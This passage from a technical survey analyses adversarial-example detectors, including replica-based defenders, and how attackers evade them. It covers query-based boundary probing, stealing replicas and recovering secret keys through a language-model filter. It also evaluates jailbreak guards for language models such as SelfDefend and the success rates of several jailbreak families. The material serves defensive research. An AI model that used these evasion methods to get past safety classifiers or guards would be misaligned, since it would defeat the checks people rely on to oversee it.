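The main drawback is that the old network has to keep running, since the correction needs its activations. Without them, the average AUC fell to 0.819, below that of a new detector. GraphRectify therefore needs an extra pass through a full network for every image, much like a replica. With the same extra pass, a defender who already has a replica could keep it running beside the new target while building a new one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested only convolutional networks and no replicas, so it is unknown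 whether their correction would work on a replica's clusters.

### How knowledge of a replica gets out

A replica must also be kept secret, because someone who knows it can design images to get past it. One danger is theft of the weights. The retraining is gentle, so the replica's weights probably stay close to the target's, although Rouhani and colleagues do not measure how close. Retraining also keeps the classification loss, so a thief would get a working classifier along with the detector. If a company guards the target carefully but gives its security team a replica on an ordinary server, the replica is easier to steal. Wang and colleagues mention that an attacker might get hold of a detector through a compromised server or a rogue employee.

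An attacker may not need to break into a computer to steal a network. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier work in which researchers recovered a network's weights or architecture from its electromagnetic signals, power consumption, timing or memory access. Replicas on a chip inside a car or camera are a particular concern because an attacker can buy the device and take it apart. The listed work concerns single networks. Several replicas running at once might give the attacker more to measure, or their signals might be hard to separate.

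An attacker can also learn about a replica from its alarms. Suppose the attacker has one picture that the detector accepts and one that it rejects, and submits an even mixture of the two. The detector's response shows which half of the range between the pictures contains the border between acceptance and rejection. The attacker can then test the midpoint of that half and keep halving the range. After ten queries, the attacker knows the border's position to about a thousandth of the original distance.

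The best measurements of this kind of leak come from detectors that look for repeated queries. A black-box attack usually sends hundreds or thousands of slightly different images, and these detectors reject any image that is too similar to an earlier one. An attack called OARS uses the rejections to work out how similar its queries can be without being rejected. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Query Provenance Analysis*, 2024), OARS succeeded 77.63% of the time against a detector called Blacklight and 87.72% against another called PIHA. A replica rejects images for a different reason, so these rates do not apply to it. But an attacker can still learn from any visible rejection which side of a border the image lies on.

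Alarms can also reveal information about other people. Debenedetti and colleagues examined a detector that stores a fingerprint of every user's queries and rejects near-duplicates. They checked whether someone else had submitted a picture by submitting it themselves and seeing if the detector rejected it. This test made no mistakes on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of which had been included in the simulated users' queries.

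In another experiment, they attacked a filter that stops a language model from repeating its training data. They added 1,000 secret keys to the filter's list without training the model on them, so any leak had to come from the filter. They then prompted the model so strongly to produce a certain continuation that, if it didn't, the filter must have blocked it. A blocked continuation was probably part of a key. By recovering each key piece by piece, they obtained about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries per key.

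A latent defender could leak a little about its training data in a similar way. In the MNIST test with the security parameter at 1%, a single replica rejected 2.9% of new digits, while its threshold was set to exclude only 1% of the training digits. If an attacker submitted equal numbers of both, about 74% of the rejected digits would be new. The leak looks small because rejections are rare and an attacker would learn almost nothing from an acceptance. This estimate is calculated from the published rates, and Rouhani and colleagues did not test for such a leak.

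The attacker may also know how the defender made the replica. Rouhani and colleagues have published their method, so someone with the target and its training data could probably build a close imitation of the replica. The target's weights may also be partly public if the company started from a freely available model. Wang and colleagues add that the best architectures are often common knowledge, and that an attacker can train a substitute for a private classifier from its outputs.

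Debenedetti and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows which components a system uses, even if the weights are secret. They argue that each component often comes in only a few standard versions and that the configuration is unlikely to stay secret.

### Limiting what gets out

A defender can hide alarms from attackers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning a suspected attacker. If the ban can come anywhere in the next 500 queries, the attacker learns only that one of the last 500 or so caused it. Wang and colleagues send the alarm to an administrator instead of the user.

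An alarm is hard to keep secret when the network's answer takes effect immediately. Wang and colleagues also block suspicious answers, so a face-recognition system that controls a door would keep it shut, and the person outside would notice. If the system opened the door to keep the alarm secret, the attack would succeed. Silent alarms are better suited to slower decisions, such as reviews of insurance claims, where a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether the detector or an employee was responsible.

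Access controls can limit how many queries are made and how many people can copy the weights. Their value depends on how easily an attacker can get around them. Chen and colleagues count how many accounts an attacker must open, assuming each one needs something like a valid credit card or telephone number. Li and colleagues assume that switching accounts costs almost nothing, which seems more realistic for a free service. Limits on who can copy the weights do not stop an employee who needs access to maintain the replicas from copying them.

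The defender could also run the replicas on separate, secure hardware that receives only the image and the target's label and returns only a verdict, so someone who broke into the target's server would not find the replicas. But the verdict still has to leave the secure hardware, and an attacker who sees it can learn from it as before. An attacker who owns the device may also be able to measure its physical signals. The San Diego group used separate chips for speed and did not test whether they protect the weights.

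Defenders can try to detect the search for an adversarial input by monitoring sequences of queries. Chen and colleagues' detector converts each image into a short list of numbers and measures its average distance from the most similar earlier queries by the same account. They set the alarm threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger it if one user submitted them all in random order. They also tested *query blinding*, in which the attacker changes each image before sending it to disguise the similarity, and found that their defence withstood it.

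OARS is harder to stop because it adjusts its queries when earlier ones are rejected. Li and colleagues therefore judge the whole sequence of queries, linking each new one to the most similar earlier ones. An attack produces a cluster of images around one starting point, then moves on and produces another, while ordinary users' queries form no such pattern. This method reduced the success rate of OARS to 4.08%, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

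Sequence detectors also have to balance detection against false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how often a broad class of these detectors can detect attacks. Results outside image recognition vary widely. In the *MalProtect* (2023) tests, query attacks evaded malware classifiers that had no sequence detector more than 70% of the time on average. Earlier sequence detectors still left the rate above 60% in most cases, but the paper's new detector kept it to about 18% at most.

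Detectors that look for similar queries are poorly suited to some uses of replicas. Rouhani and colleagues had driverless vehicles, drones and video surveillance in mind, but successive frames from a camera are nearly identical, so these detectors would flag ordinary video. On a public website, an attacker can spread a search for an adversarial input over many accounts. The defender can pool all users' queries in response, but that creates the privacy leak that Debenedetti and colleagues exploited.

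Chen and colleagues also point out that their method can't detect attacks prepared without querying the system. Someone who has stolen a replica and the target can do the whole search for an adversarial image on a private computer and submit only the result.

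## What knowledge of the replica is worth to an attacker

The value of a stolen replica depends on how far the attacker could get without it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured this for ten detectors that other researchers had proposed over the previous year. They attacked each one with knowledge of the target alone, with knowledge of how the defender had trained the detector, and with the detector's parameters. Several of the ten classify an input by hidden activations, as a latent defender does, though none is a replica.

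### Knowing only the target

In the San Diego group's main tests, the attackers knew only the target, and AUC scores ranged from 0.820 to 0.996. Carlini and Wagner think any detector should pass such a test, but six of the ten they examined did much worse on it than their developers had reported. The developers had often used weak attacks. One detector, a small network attached to the target's hidden layers, caught 99% of images from the fast gradient sign method or the saliency map attack. Against the stronger Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 81% and rejected 28% of legitimate images.

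Of the ten detectors, *kernel density estimation* is the most similar to the latent defender. It measures how densely the training images of the assigned class surround an input in the target's last hidden layer, and rejects the input if the density is too low. This worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image lay in a denser region than the original photograph 80% of the time.

That result fits poorly with the San Diego group's hypothesis that adversarial examples fall in sparse regions. However, it comes from an ordinary network, and retraining rearranges the activations. The group's 16 replicas detected the same attack on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.929, so retraining may create a separation that the original network lacks. But an attacker who knows about the separation can try to produce an adversarial image that falls on the same side as normal images.

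### Knowing the recipe

An attacker who knows how the defender built the detector can build an imitation, find an image that gets past it, and hope that the image also gets past the real one. The table shows Carlini and Wagner's results on MNIST against three detectors. The first gives the target an eleventh class for adversarial images. The second is a separate network that learns to tell adversarial images from legitimate ones. The third, the dropout detector, runs the target many times with random units switched off and flags the image if the answers vary.

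| Detector | Caught when the attacker is unaware | Attacker's success knowing the recipe | Attacker's success with the parameters | Extra distortion needed with the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh class | 98.5% | 98% | 100% | 10% |
| Separate network | 98% | 98% | 100% | 13% |
| Dropout | 75% | 90% | 98% | 80% |

Distortion here is the length of the change to the image, and the last column compares it with what an unprotected network requires.

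A defense loses most of its protection once the attacker knows how it was built, even if its parameters stay secret. Knowing the parameters mainly helps the attacker change the input less. Against a defense based on dropout, an attacker without the parameters could still succeed 98% of the time, but needed 15% more distortion than an attacker who had them.

The detector attached to the hidden layers gave a similar result. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of it on different halves of the data and attacked one of them. The images made to fool that copy also got past the other 84% of the time, and 98% of the time with 28% more distortion. They report these figures for MNIST but describe the detector as a CIFAR-10 one, so "MNIST" may be a mistake.

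Keeping the parameters secret therefore gave these defenders little protection. Rouhani and colleagues tested their replicas only against unaware attackers and attackers with full knowledge, so conclusions about attackers with partial knowledge have to rest on other work.

A replica could be easier to imitate than any of these detectors, because an attacker who has the target can start from the same weights as the defender. The differences between the attacker's replica and the defender's would then come from the order of the training images, changes to the data and the defender's choice of settings.

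Networks derived from one another also share weaknesses. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, use this to recognise stolen models. They look for images that fool a source network and the networks derived from it, but not networks that someone else trained independently for the same task. If a suspect network gives the source's wrong answers on enough of these images, it is probably a copy. They call the images *conferrable* and score them as follows:

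conferrability = T_derived × (1 − T_independent)

Each T is the share of networks of that kind that give the source's wrong label. On CIFAR-10, with the smallest changes tested, the share was 85% for derived networks and 42% for independent ones, so the score was 0.85 × (1 − 0.42), or about 0.49. With the largest changes, the shares rose to 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24. Derived networks are much more likely to mislabel conferrable examples, but independent networks can mislabel them too.

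The derived networks in this test started from new random weights and learned only from the source's outputs. The examples also worked after several kinds of fine-tuning, in which a network keeps most of the source's weights and is trained a little further. A replica resembles these fine-tuned networks, so it may share many of the target's weaknesses. If it assigns an image to the same wrong class as the target does, the activations may well lie close to that class's centre, in which case the latent defender will accept the image.

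This is an inference, because Lukas and colleagues compared labels instead of distances, and the clustering loss changes a network in a more targeted way than ordinary fine-tuning does. The low transfer that Rouhani and colleagues report between the target and its replicas is weak evidence against it, because their attacks took only the target into account. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 derived and 18 independent networks and searched for images that separated the two groups, and an attacker could similarly select images for transfer.

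Training a derived network from scratch on adversarial images removed most of the shared weaknesses. With slightly larger changes, such networks gave the source's wrong label only 15% of the time. The replicas in the chain are trained in a related way, but each starts from the target's weights, so it is unclear how much of this benefit they get.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, are more optimistic about defenders' chances. They argue that attackers often can't risk failing, and that nobody can predict whether a given image will transfer. Someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for example, would not accept a 20% chance of arrest.

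To test this, Katzir and Elovici trained 102 networks with the same design and the same CIFAR-10 data, but different random starting weights. They made matching adversarial images on two of the networks and tried them on the other 100. Both versions of an image had the same outcome in 80% of cases, or 82% when the networks also had to choose the same wrong label. In most of these cases, neither version fooled the network. When they left out images that had fooled none of the 100 networks, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. An attacker who tests an image on their own network would therefore learn little about how it will do on another network.

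In a separate experiment with 101 networks, an average of 36% of the images transferred, and 23% transferred with the same wrong label. The second figure is more relevant to a replica because the detector compares the replica's activations with the class that the target chose.

A replica is less protected than these results suggest. The unpredictability came from random starting weights, but a replica starts with the target's weights, which an attacker who has the target knows. Katzir and Elovici also used images very close to the decision boundary, where a slight difference between two networks changes the answer. Carlini and Wagner's attacks transferred much more reliably when they pushed the image further into the wrong class. The argument is strongest when a single alarm has serious consequences for the attacker and the defender has kept the number and settings of the replicas secret.

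### The joint evasion problem

With the parameters of the target and all the replicas, an attacker no longer has to rely on transfer. The task is to find the smallest change that makes the target err while every defender stays below its threshold:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖

subject to F(x′) = t, where t ≠ y,

and ‖Cₙᵗ − fₙ(x′)‖ ≤ τₙᵗ for every replica n = 1, …, N

Here x is the original image, y its correct class, and F(x′) the label that the target gives the altered image x′. The normalised activations in replica n are fₙ(x′), the centre of the wrong class t in that replica is Cₙᵗ, and the threshold is τₙᵗ. With 16 replicas, x′ has to meet 17 conditions, and every pixel must also stay within the permitted range.

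The same wrong class t appears in all the conditions, so if the target labels a stop sign "yield", every replica must place the picture near its own centre for yield signs.

No known method is sure to find the smallest such change for a large network. Attackers usually combine the conditions into a single quantity that falls as the image comes closer to meeting them, and use gradients to reduce it. This search can fail even if a suitable image exists, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the detector is robust.

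The conditions are easier to meet together when the networks are similar. For a small change δ, each condition becomes approximately gₙ · δ ≥ b, where gₙ is the direction of change that helps most with that condition and b is how much progress the attacker needs. In the examples that follow, b is 1 and every gₙ has length 1. If gₙ is (1, 0) for both the target and one replica, the change (1, 0) satisfies both conditions, so the replica doesn't force the attacker to make a larger change. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the smallest change that satisfies both is (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. If they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no change satisfies both.

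For M conditions whose directions all have the same cosine similarity ρ with one another, the shortest change has length

√(M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ))

If the 17 conditions are at right angles, the attacker's change to the input must be 4.1 times as long as for the target alone. This factor falls to 1.4 at a similarity of 0.5 and to 1.05 at 0.9. Sixteen replicas that respond much like the target would therefore multiply the defender's computation by 17 while requiring only 5% more distortion from the attacker.

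The replicas' directions could be quite similar because the replicas start from shared weights and train gently. The San Diego group tries to prevent this by training the replicas in a chain, each on changes that disturb the previous one. Rouhani and colleagues do not report measurements of how similar the directions are, but they tested how well the replicas withstand a joint attack.

### The adaptive test on MNIST

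For this test, Rouhani and colleagues used a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that takes the replicas into account. The table shows the share of attacks the defence stopped and the average distortion, as a multiple of the distortion needed without the defence.

| Replicas | 1% setting, attacks stopped | 1% setting, distortion | 5% setting, attacks stopped | 5% setting, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
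| 1 | 43% | 1.04 | 46% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 53% | 1.11 | 63% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.12 | 69% | 1.28 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.31 | 81% | 1.63 |
| 16 | 66% | 1.38 | 84% | 1.57 |

Adding replicas makes the attack harder, but by much less than if the replicas acted independently. Two replicas that each stopped 43% of attacks independently would together stop 68%, compared with the measured 53%. At the 1% setting, going from four replicas to 16 quadruples the defenders' work and stops only another 2% of attacks.

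The distortion is consistent with partly shared weaknesses. In the simplified calculation above, 17 conditions raise the distortion to 1.57 times the undefended level if the cosine similarity is about 0.37. This estimate is rough because real boundaries curve and some conditions are harder to meet than others. The slight fall from 1.63 with eight replicas to 1.57 with 16 may be noise. If the averages include only successful attacks, the fall could also have occurred because the images requiring the largest changes dropped out.

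An attacker who holds all the parameters can test images privately, so the 84% figure is not their chance of being caught. At a success rate of 16%, they need about six starting images on average to find one that works. The defence is more useful when the attacker has to alter a particular image, for example to change the amount on one cheque.

The 5% setting also causes more false alarms. With 16 replicas, the detector rejects 27.6% of legitimate digits. A detector that rejected inputs at random at the same rate would stop 27.6% of attacks.

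The main limitation of the San Diego group's test is that it used MNIST. Carlini and Wagner warn against relying on this dataset because defences that did well on its handwritten digits often failed on the photographs in CIFAR-10. Kernel density estimation, for instance, forced the informed attacker to use 1.86 times the normal distortion on MNIST. That is more than any number of replicas did in the San Diego group's test, though the two experiments used different networks, so the multiples are not strictly comparable. On CIFAR-10, kernel density estimation didn't even stop an attacker who was unaware of it.

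MNIST can also make a detector look better than it is for trivial reasons. The border pixels of its images are almost always black, and standard attacks change them slightly. Carlini and Wagner found that one of the ten detectors was detecting this difference, which an attacker can remove by leaving the border unchanged.

The test left out the input defender, which checks small patches of the image. Rouhani and colleagues excluded it because it is not differentiable, so an attacker can't get a usable gradient from it, and they wanted a fair comparison with earlier defences. They add that it would easily catch highly distorted images. Including it could make the system stronger than it appears in the table, but with more false alarms. However, some attacks work without gradients, and an attacker can also limit the distortion detectable in the patches, so only a test of the complete system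 could show how much the input defender helps.

*DeepFense* is also unclear about what its attacker knew. It claims robustness against an attacker who knows everything about the target and its defenders, but its formal description of that attacker mentions only the target's algorithm, design and parameters. The attack must have used the replicas somehow, because its distortion rises with their number.

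Both papers compare the replicas with three earlier defences, which stopped 1%, 0% and 0% of attacks. The 2018 article by Rouhani and colleagues calls the attacks on the earlier defences grey-box, while *DeepFense* presents the same numbers as white-box results. If the attackers lacked parameters, the earlier defences failed against weaker attackers, and the comparison understates the replicas' lead. The table also omits the earlier defences' false-positive rates, which a user would need when choosing a defence.

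Finally, the same people designed the defence and the attack on it. They reasonably started by adapting software that Carlini had published for attacking MagNet, and they released their own software and invited others to attack it. But an attack that suits one defence can fail against another for reasons unrelated to robustness. The dropout detector caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, but 98% got through after they changed the quantity that the attack minimises. The 84% for the replicas is therefore best read as an upper limit on their protection, since a better attack could only lower it.

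### A detector that stopped 99% of attacks

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) shows how much a good informed attack can outperform a weak one. The paper examines a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the target's *logits* (its class scores before softmax) change. In ordinary adversarial images, noise tends to raise the score of the true class. The detector's developers reported that it caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false-positive rate of 1%.

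The developers had suggested that an informed attacker look for images that remain adversarial under added noise. Hosseini and colleagues tried this, and the detector still caught 49% to 88% of the images at a false-positive rate of 5%, depending on the amount of noise. They then made images whose logits, both with and without noise, resembled those of legitimate images in the wrong class, and the detection rate fell to 2.2% or less.

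Flagging images at random would catch 5% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The detector therefore rated the altered images as more normal than real photographs, probably because they resembled the average photograph of a class, while real photographs vary around that average.

A new detector trained on these images caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% of the images made once the attack took the new detector into account. Hosseini and colleagues attacked the detector and retrained it on the results for many rounds, but the final version still caught only 2.9%.

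They attribute the failure to the detector's reliance on a property that the target doesn't need to classify well. An image can have normal logits for a yield sign and still be a picture of a stop sign. The same objection applies to latent defenders, because the target's task doesn't require an image to lie near a particular centre in another network. The class centre also gives an attacker a clear pattern to imitate. With replicas, though, the attacker has to use a single image to imitate a different pattern in each network, which is harder if the networks really differ.

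### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands all changes up to a size ε can be turned, given unlimited computing time, into a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2. The difference in difficulty between detection and correct classification is therefore smaller than it looks, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

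The proof requires a precise definition. A detector, combined with the network it protects, is robust for an image x if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every altered version within distance ε, either rejects it or gives the correct label. Tramèr's classifier uses such a detector to label an image z:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, use the label it gives.
2. If it rejects z, search all the images within distance ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.
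3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose z is an altered version of x, at most ε/2 away from it. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct by definition. If it rejects z, the search must find an accepted image within ε/2 of z, because x is one. The search may find a different image w, but w is at most ε/2 from z and therefore at most ε from x. The detector gives the correct label to every image it accepts within that distance of x, so the classifier's answer is correct too.

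Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 into a detector that withstands changes up to ε. The detector rejects z whenever any image within ε/2 of z gets a different label. If it accepts some z within ε of x, then the classifier gives the same label to z and everything within ε/2 of it, including the midpoint between z and x. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the label for z is correct. Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

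Nobody could carry out the search exactly for a large network, so the proof is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors, not for building classifiers. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any that researchers have built, either its developers have made a major discovery they didn't report or the results are wrong. The implied classifier may use extra computing time, but Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use that time to build one this good, and that the evidence points to a shortage of training data as the main obstacle. His construction needs no more data than the detector did.

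He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied classifiers more robust than the best at the time. For NIC, the detector that compares a network's layers with each other, the CIFAR-10 results implied a classifier that was right on at least 96% of images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255. The best real classifier was right on 85%. Another detector's CIFAR-10 results implied 75% accuracy, compared with 30% for the best real classifier.

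On MNIST, one detector supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace an image of a four with an image of a nine.

To obtain these figures, Tramèr adds up everything that can go wrong:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed − target's ordinary error rate

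By the same sum, leaving aside the target's ordinary errors, 16 replicas at the 5% setting score 1 − 0.276 − 0.16, or about 56%. At the 1% setting, 16 replicas score about 58%, and so do four. The stricter setting stops more attacks but also rejects more legitimate digits, and the two effects roughly cancel. By this measure, 12 of the 16 replicas at the 1% setting add nothing.

The scores can't be compared directly with those of robust classifiers, because the MNIST test reports an average distortion instead of a fixed limit on the attacker, and an AUC doesn't show how many attacks and legitimate inputs the detector handles correctly at any particular threshold. But the proof does apply to the claim in the 2018 article that information about density could make a model "arbitrary robust". A detector that achieved this against informed attackers would also solve robust classification, if computing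 time is ignored.

Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. The noise detector that Hosseini and colleagues defeated was one of the two that passed it. Tramèr put its robust accuracy at 66%, below the 79% that the best classifier reached at half the distance.

The proof concerns only whether an image that evades the detector exists, so it doesn't limit how much a detector can help when attackers can't find that image. A secret replica might therefore be valuable, if it stayed secret and attacks developed on imitations of it didn't work on the replica itself. The proof also doesn't cover every kind of attack. It requires a measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and the usual measure for a sticker on a stop sign, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property.

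### Where evasion becomes expensive

Some detectors hold up better than others against informed attackers. The dropout detector forced Carlini and Wagner to use about five times the normal distortion on CIFAR-10, the largest increase for any of the ten detectors on that data set, though the changes were still invisible to a person. They call it the only one that they did not completely break. The attacker can't know which units will be off during the next check, so the image has to work for almost any combination. This is much like the difficulty of transfer, even though the attacker knows all the parameters.

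Replicas with fixed weights don't create this uncertainty. If the defender picked one of 16 replicas at random for each input, an attacker who held all 16 could still look for an image that passes every one of them, which is the joint problem again. Picking one at random would save computation but wouldn't make that problem harder. Adding fresh random noise to the replicas' weights before each check would make it harder, but would probably also cause more false alarms.

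GraphRectify, the method for moving a detector to a new network, has fixed weights too, and it did fairly well against attacks on both the classifier and the detector. But it trains on adversarial images, and given the experience of Hosseini and colleagues, such a detector may do less well against a different informed attack.

Certified detectors avoid this doubt because they come with a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can succeed, but they are less accurate. The best one that Tramèr discusses guarantees the right outcome for 37% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. A certified classifier guarantees 39% at half that size, almost exactly as his proof predicts.

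The detectors that failed completely each checked a property that an attacker could correct while keeping the wrong label. An attacker can keep border pixels black and make logits look average while the target still misclassifies the input. Evasion is harder when correcting one property makes another worse, or when the attacker doesn't know which properties will be checked. For replicas, the difficulty depends on whether a change that moves the target towards the wrong class also moves the replicas towards it.

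Before deploying anything, a defender can measure how much knowledge of the replicas helps an attacker. The most informative test would use the defender's own kind of data and give people who did not design the defence full access to the target and replicas. These testers would try several attacks, including some that don't need gradients, with the same limit on distortion each time. If 16 replicas do hardly better than four under those conditions, the other 12 are not worth running. If evading all the replicas takes only a little more distortion than fooling the target alone, the money would be better spent on making the target itself more robust.

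## Language models that guard language models

An exact copy of a language model can help detect attacks, unlike an exact copy of an image classifier. A language model continues a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Depending on its instructions, the same model can answer a request or classify it as acceptable or unacceptable. A defender can therefore run a second, unaltered copy of the model and instruct it to check whether the user's prompt is acceptable.

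Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with making weapons, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. A successful adversarial image produces a wrong label, but a successful jailbreak may produce an accurate answer that the model should have refused to give. The guard usually reads the same prompt as the target and returns its judgement in words, rather than measuring internal distances as a latent defender does.

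### How SelfDefend works

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents its system, SelfDefend, as a general defence against jailbreaks. The design is based on the *shadow stack* in computer security. When a program calls a function, it stores the address it must return to in an area of memory called the stack. An attacker who overflows neighbouring memory can overwrite that address and redirect the program. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of the address elsewhere, and the computer stops the program if the two copies differ.

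SelfDefend adopts the second copy and the checkpoint but not the comparison. Two copies of an address should be identical, while SelfDefend's two models do different jobs:

1. The system sends the user's prompt to the target. At the same time, it puts the prompt inside a *detection prompt* and sends that to the guard.
2. The target starts to write its answer, but the system holds the answer back.
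3. If the guard outputs "No", meaning that it found no violation, the system releases the answer.
4. If the guard names something harmful, the user gets a standard refusal that mentions it.

There are two detection prompts. The *direct* prompt asks the guard to copy out any part of the text that might break its safety rules. The *intent* prompt, which includes two worked examples, asks it to summarise what the user really wants and then judge the summary.

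A harmful answer reaches the user only if the target produces one and the guard misses it. Suppose the target complies with 30% of jailbreaks and the guard misses 10%. If the two fail independently, 3% of jailbreaks succeed. If the target complies with every jailbreak the guard misses, 10% succeed.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) first presented the idea in February 2024, in *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, where they made the stronger claim that every jailbreak must eventually contain a harmful request, which a guard can pick out. They tried one example of each of three kinds of jailbreak by hand and left attacks on the guard itself for later work. The intent prompt in the full version addresses disguised requests, which may contain no openly harmful passage.

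### A smaller guard

GPT-4 is expensive to run as a guard, and using it means sending users' prompts to OpenAI. Wang and colleagues therefore trained smaller guards on GPT-4's judgements. They ran 38,961 prompts from a public Anthropic collection through GPT-4, once with each detection prompt. They then used 80% of the answers to fine-tune two guards, one for each detection prompt, from Llama-2-7b, an open Meta model with about 7 billion weights.

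The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + s · BA

Here s is a fixed scale, and B and A are narrow matrices. With the chosen width of 8, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million weights in the matrix itself. The guard is therefore a replica of Llama-2 with a small addition, though it usually protects a different model.

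### Jailbreaks before and after

Wang and colleagues tested ten attack methods from five families: jailbreaks written by people, found by automated optimisation, generated by other language models, disguised, or translated (here, into Bengali). The table shows the average success rate over the ten methods, calculated from their results.

| Target | No guard | Target as its own guard, direct | Target as its own guard, intent | Tuned guard, direct | Tuned guard, intent |
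|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 60% | 24% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 5% | 9% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 58% | not tested | not tested | 12% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | not tested | not tested | 12% | 11% |

GPT-3.5, acting as its own guard with the direct prompt, let through 98% of the human-written jailbreaks. The intent prompt helped it a lot. GPT-4 did better with the direct prompt. An unaltered copy can therefore be a good guard, but how good depends heavily on the model and on how the defender words the question.

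The tuned guards did about as well on average as GPT-4 guarding itself with the intent prompt, but the results differed widely on some kinds of prompt. Against one kind of disguised request, GPT-4 with the direct tuned guard failed 58% of the time, compared with 4% when GPT-4 guarded itself. The tuned guards, which were trained only on English, also missed more than half of the Bengali prompts. The combined system did much better on the Bengali prompts because GPT-4 refused most of them itself.

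Blocking a prompt if either of the two tuned guards flagged it reduced the average for GPT-4 to about 6%. As with the image replicas, adding guards increased false alarms.

For nine of the ten methods, an attack counts as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase, even if the answer is vague or useless. The success rates therefore probably overstate how much harmful help an attacker would get, with or without a guard. All the models in the table date from early 2024 or earlier.

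### Ordinary requests and delay

Without a guard, GPT-4 answered 97.3% of 805 ordinary requests. As its own guard, it answered 94.6% with the direct prompt and 97.0% with the intent prompt. With the direct prompt, it therefore answered about one fewer request in every 37, which is a lot for a service with millions of users, although Wang and colleagues call the effect negligible.

The added delay was small because the guard runs while the target is writing. In three of the four set-ups with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 95% of ordinary requests took no longer than they did without the guard. Averaged over all attacks and ordinary requests, the tuned guards added 0.03 seconds with the direct prompt and 0.08 seconds with the intent prompt. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that checks the prompt before the target starts, added 0.51 seconds.

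These figures compare total times. If the guard needs one second and the full answer takes five, the guard adds nothing to the total time, but a user who normally sees the first words at once now waits a second for them. The wait is longer with the intent prompt, because the guard writes a summary before its verdict.

Running the two models side by side does not save computation, because using the target as its own guard adds a second run of a large model for every request, much as an image replica does. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, measures efficiency by GPU memory use as well as delay.

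### Whether guard and target fail together

A guard built from the target might miss the same jailbreaks that work on the target. SelfDefend's results seem at first to confirm this. GPT-4, guarding itself with the direct prompt, missed 11 of 100 jailbreaks from one automated method. The target complied with 10 of those 11, but with only 33 of the 100 overall. If the guard's and target's failures were independent, the target would have complied with about four of the 11.

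But the direct tuned guard, which has a different base model, missed 17 jailbreaks from the same method, and GPT-4 complied with 15 of them. So the overlap doesn't require shared weights. The rewriting may have made some of the jailbreaks so mild that both models were right to let them through.

The results also allow a rough test of whether a shared base model matters, though Wang and colleagues did not set out to test this. The tuned guards and one of the targets, Llama-2-7b-chat, both descend from Llama-2-7b. If sharing a base model matters, the prompts that the guard misses should be especially effective against this target. The table covers the 1,000 jailbreaks written by people and is calculated from the published rates for the direct tuned guard.

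| Target | Complied with prompts the guard missed | Complied with prompts the guard caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 12% | 2% |

The gap is wider for Llama-2 than for Mistral, as expected if related models share weaknesses. But it is just as wide for GPT-3.5, which is unrelated to the guard. GPT-4's gap is smaller in percentage points, yet its compliance rate was six times as high on the prompts that the guard missed. This may be because the guard was trained on GPT-4's judgements and picked up some of its weaknesses.

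This is weak evidence either way, because the targets differ in much more than their origin. A proper test would be to train guards from two base models on the same data, then pair each guard with targets from both families. In image recognition, networks derived from one another share many weaknesses, so it would be unwise to assume that language models don't.

### Reading the target's activations

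A defender can avoid running a second large model by attaching a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations the target already produces. This is the language-model version of the hidden-layer detectors for images. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get one score per token.

Anthropic started with the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which two models separate from the target act as guards. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the target writes it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation.

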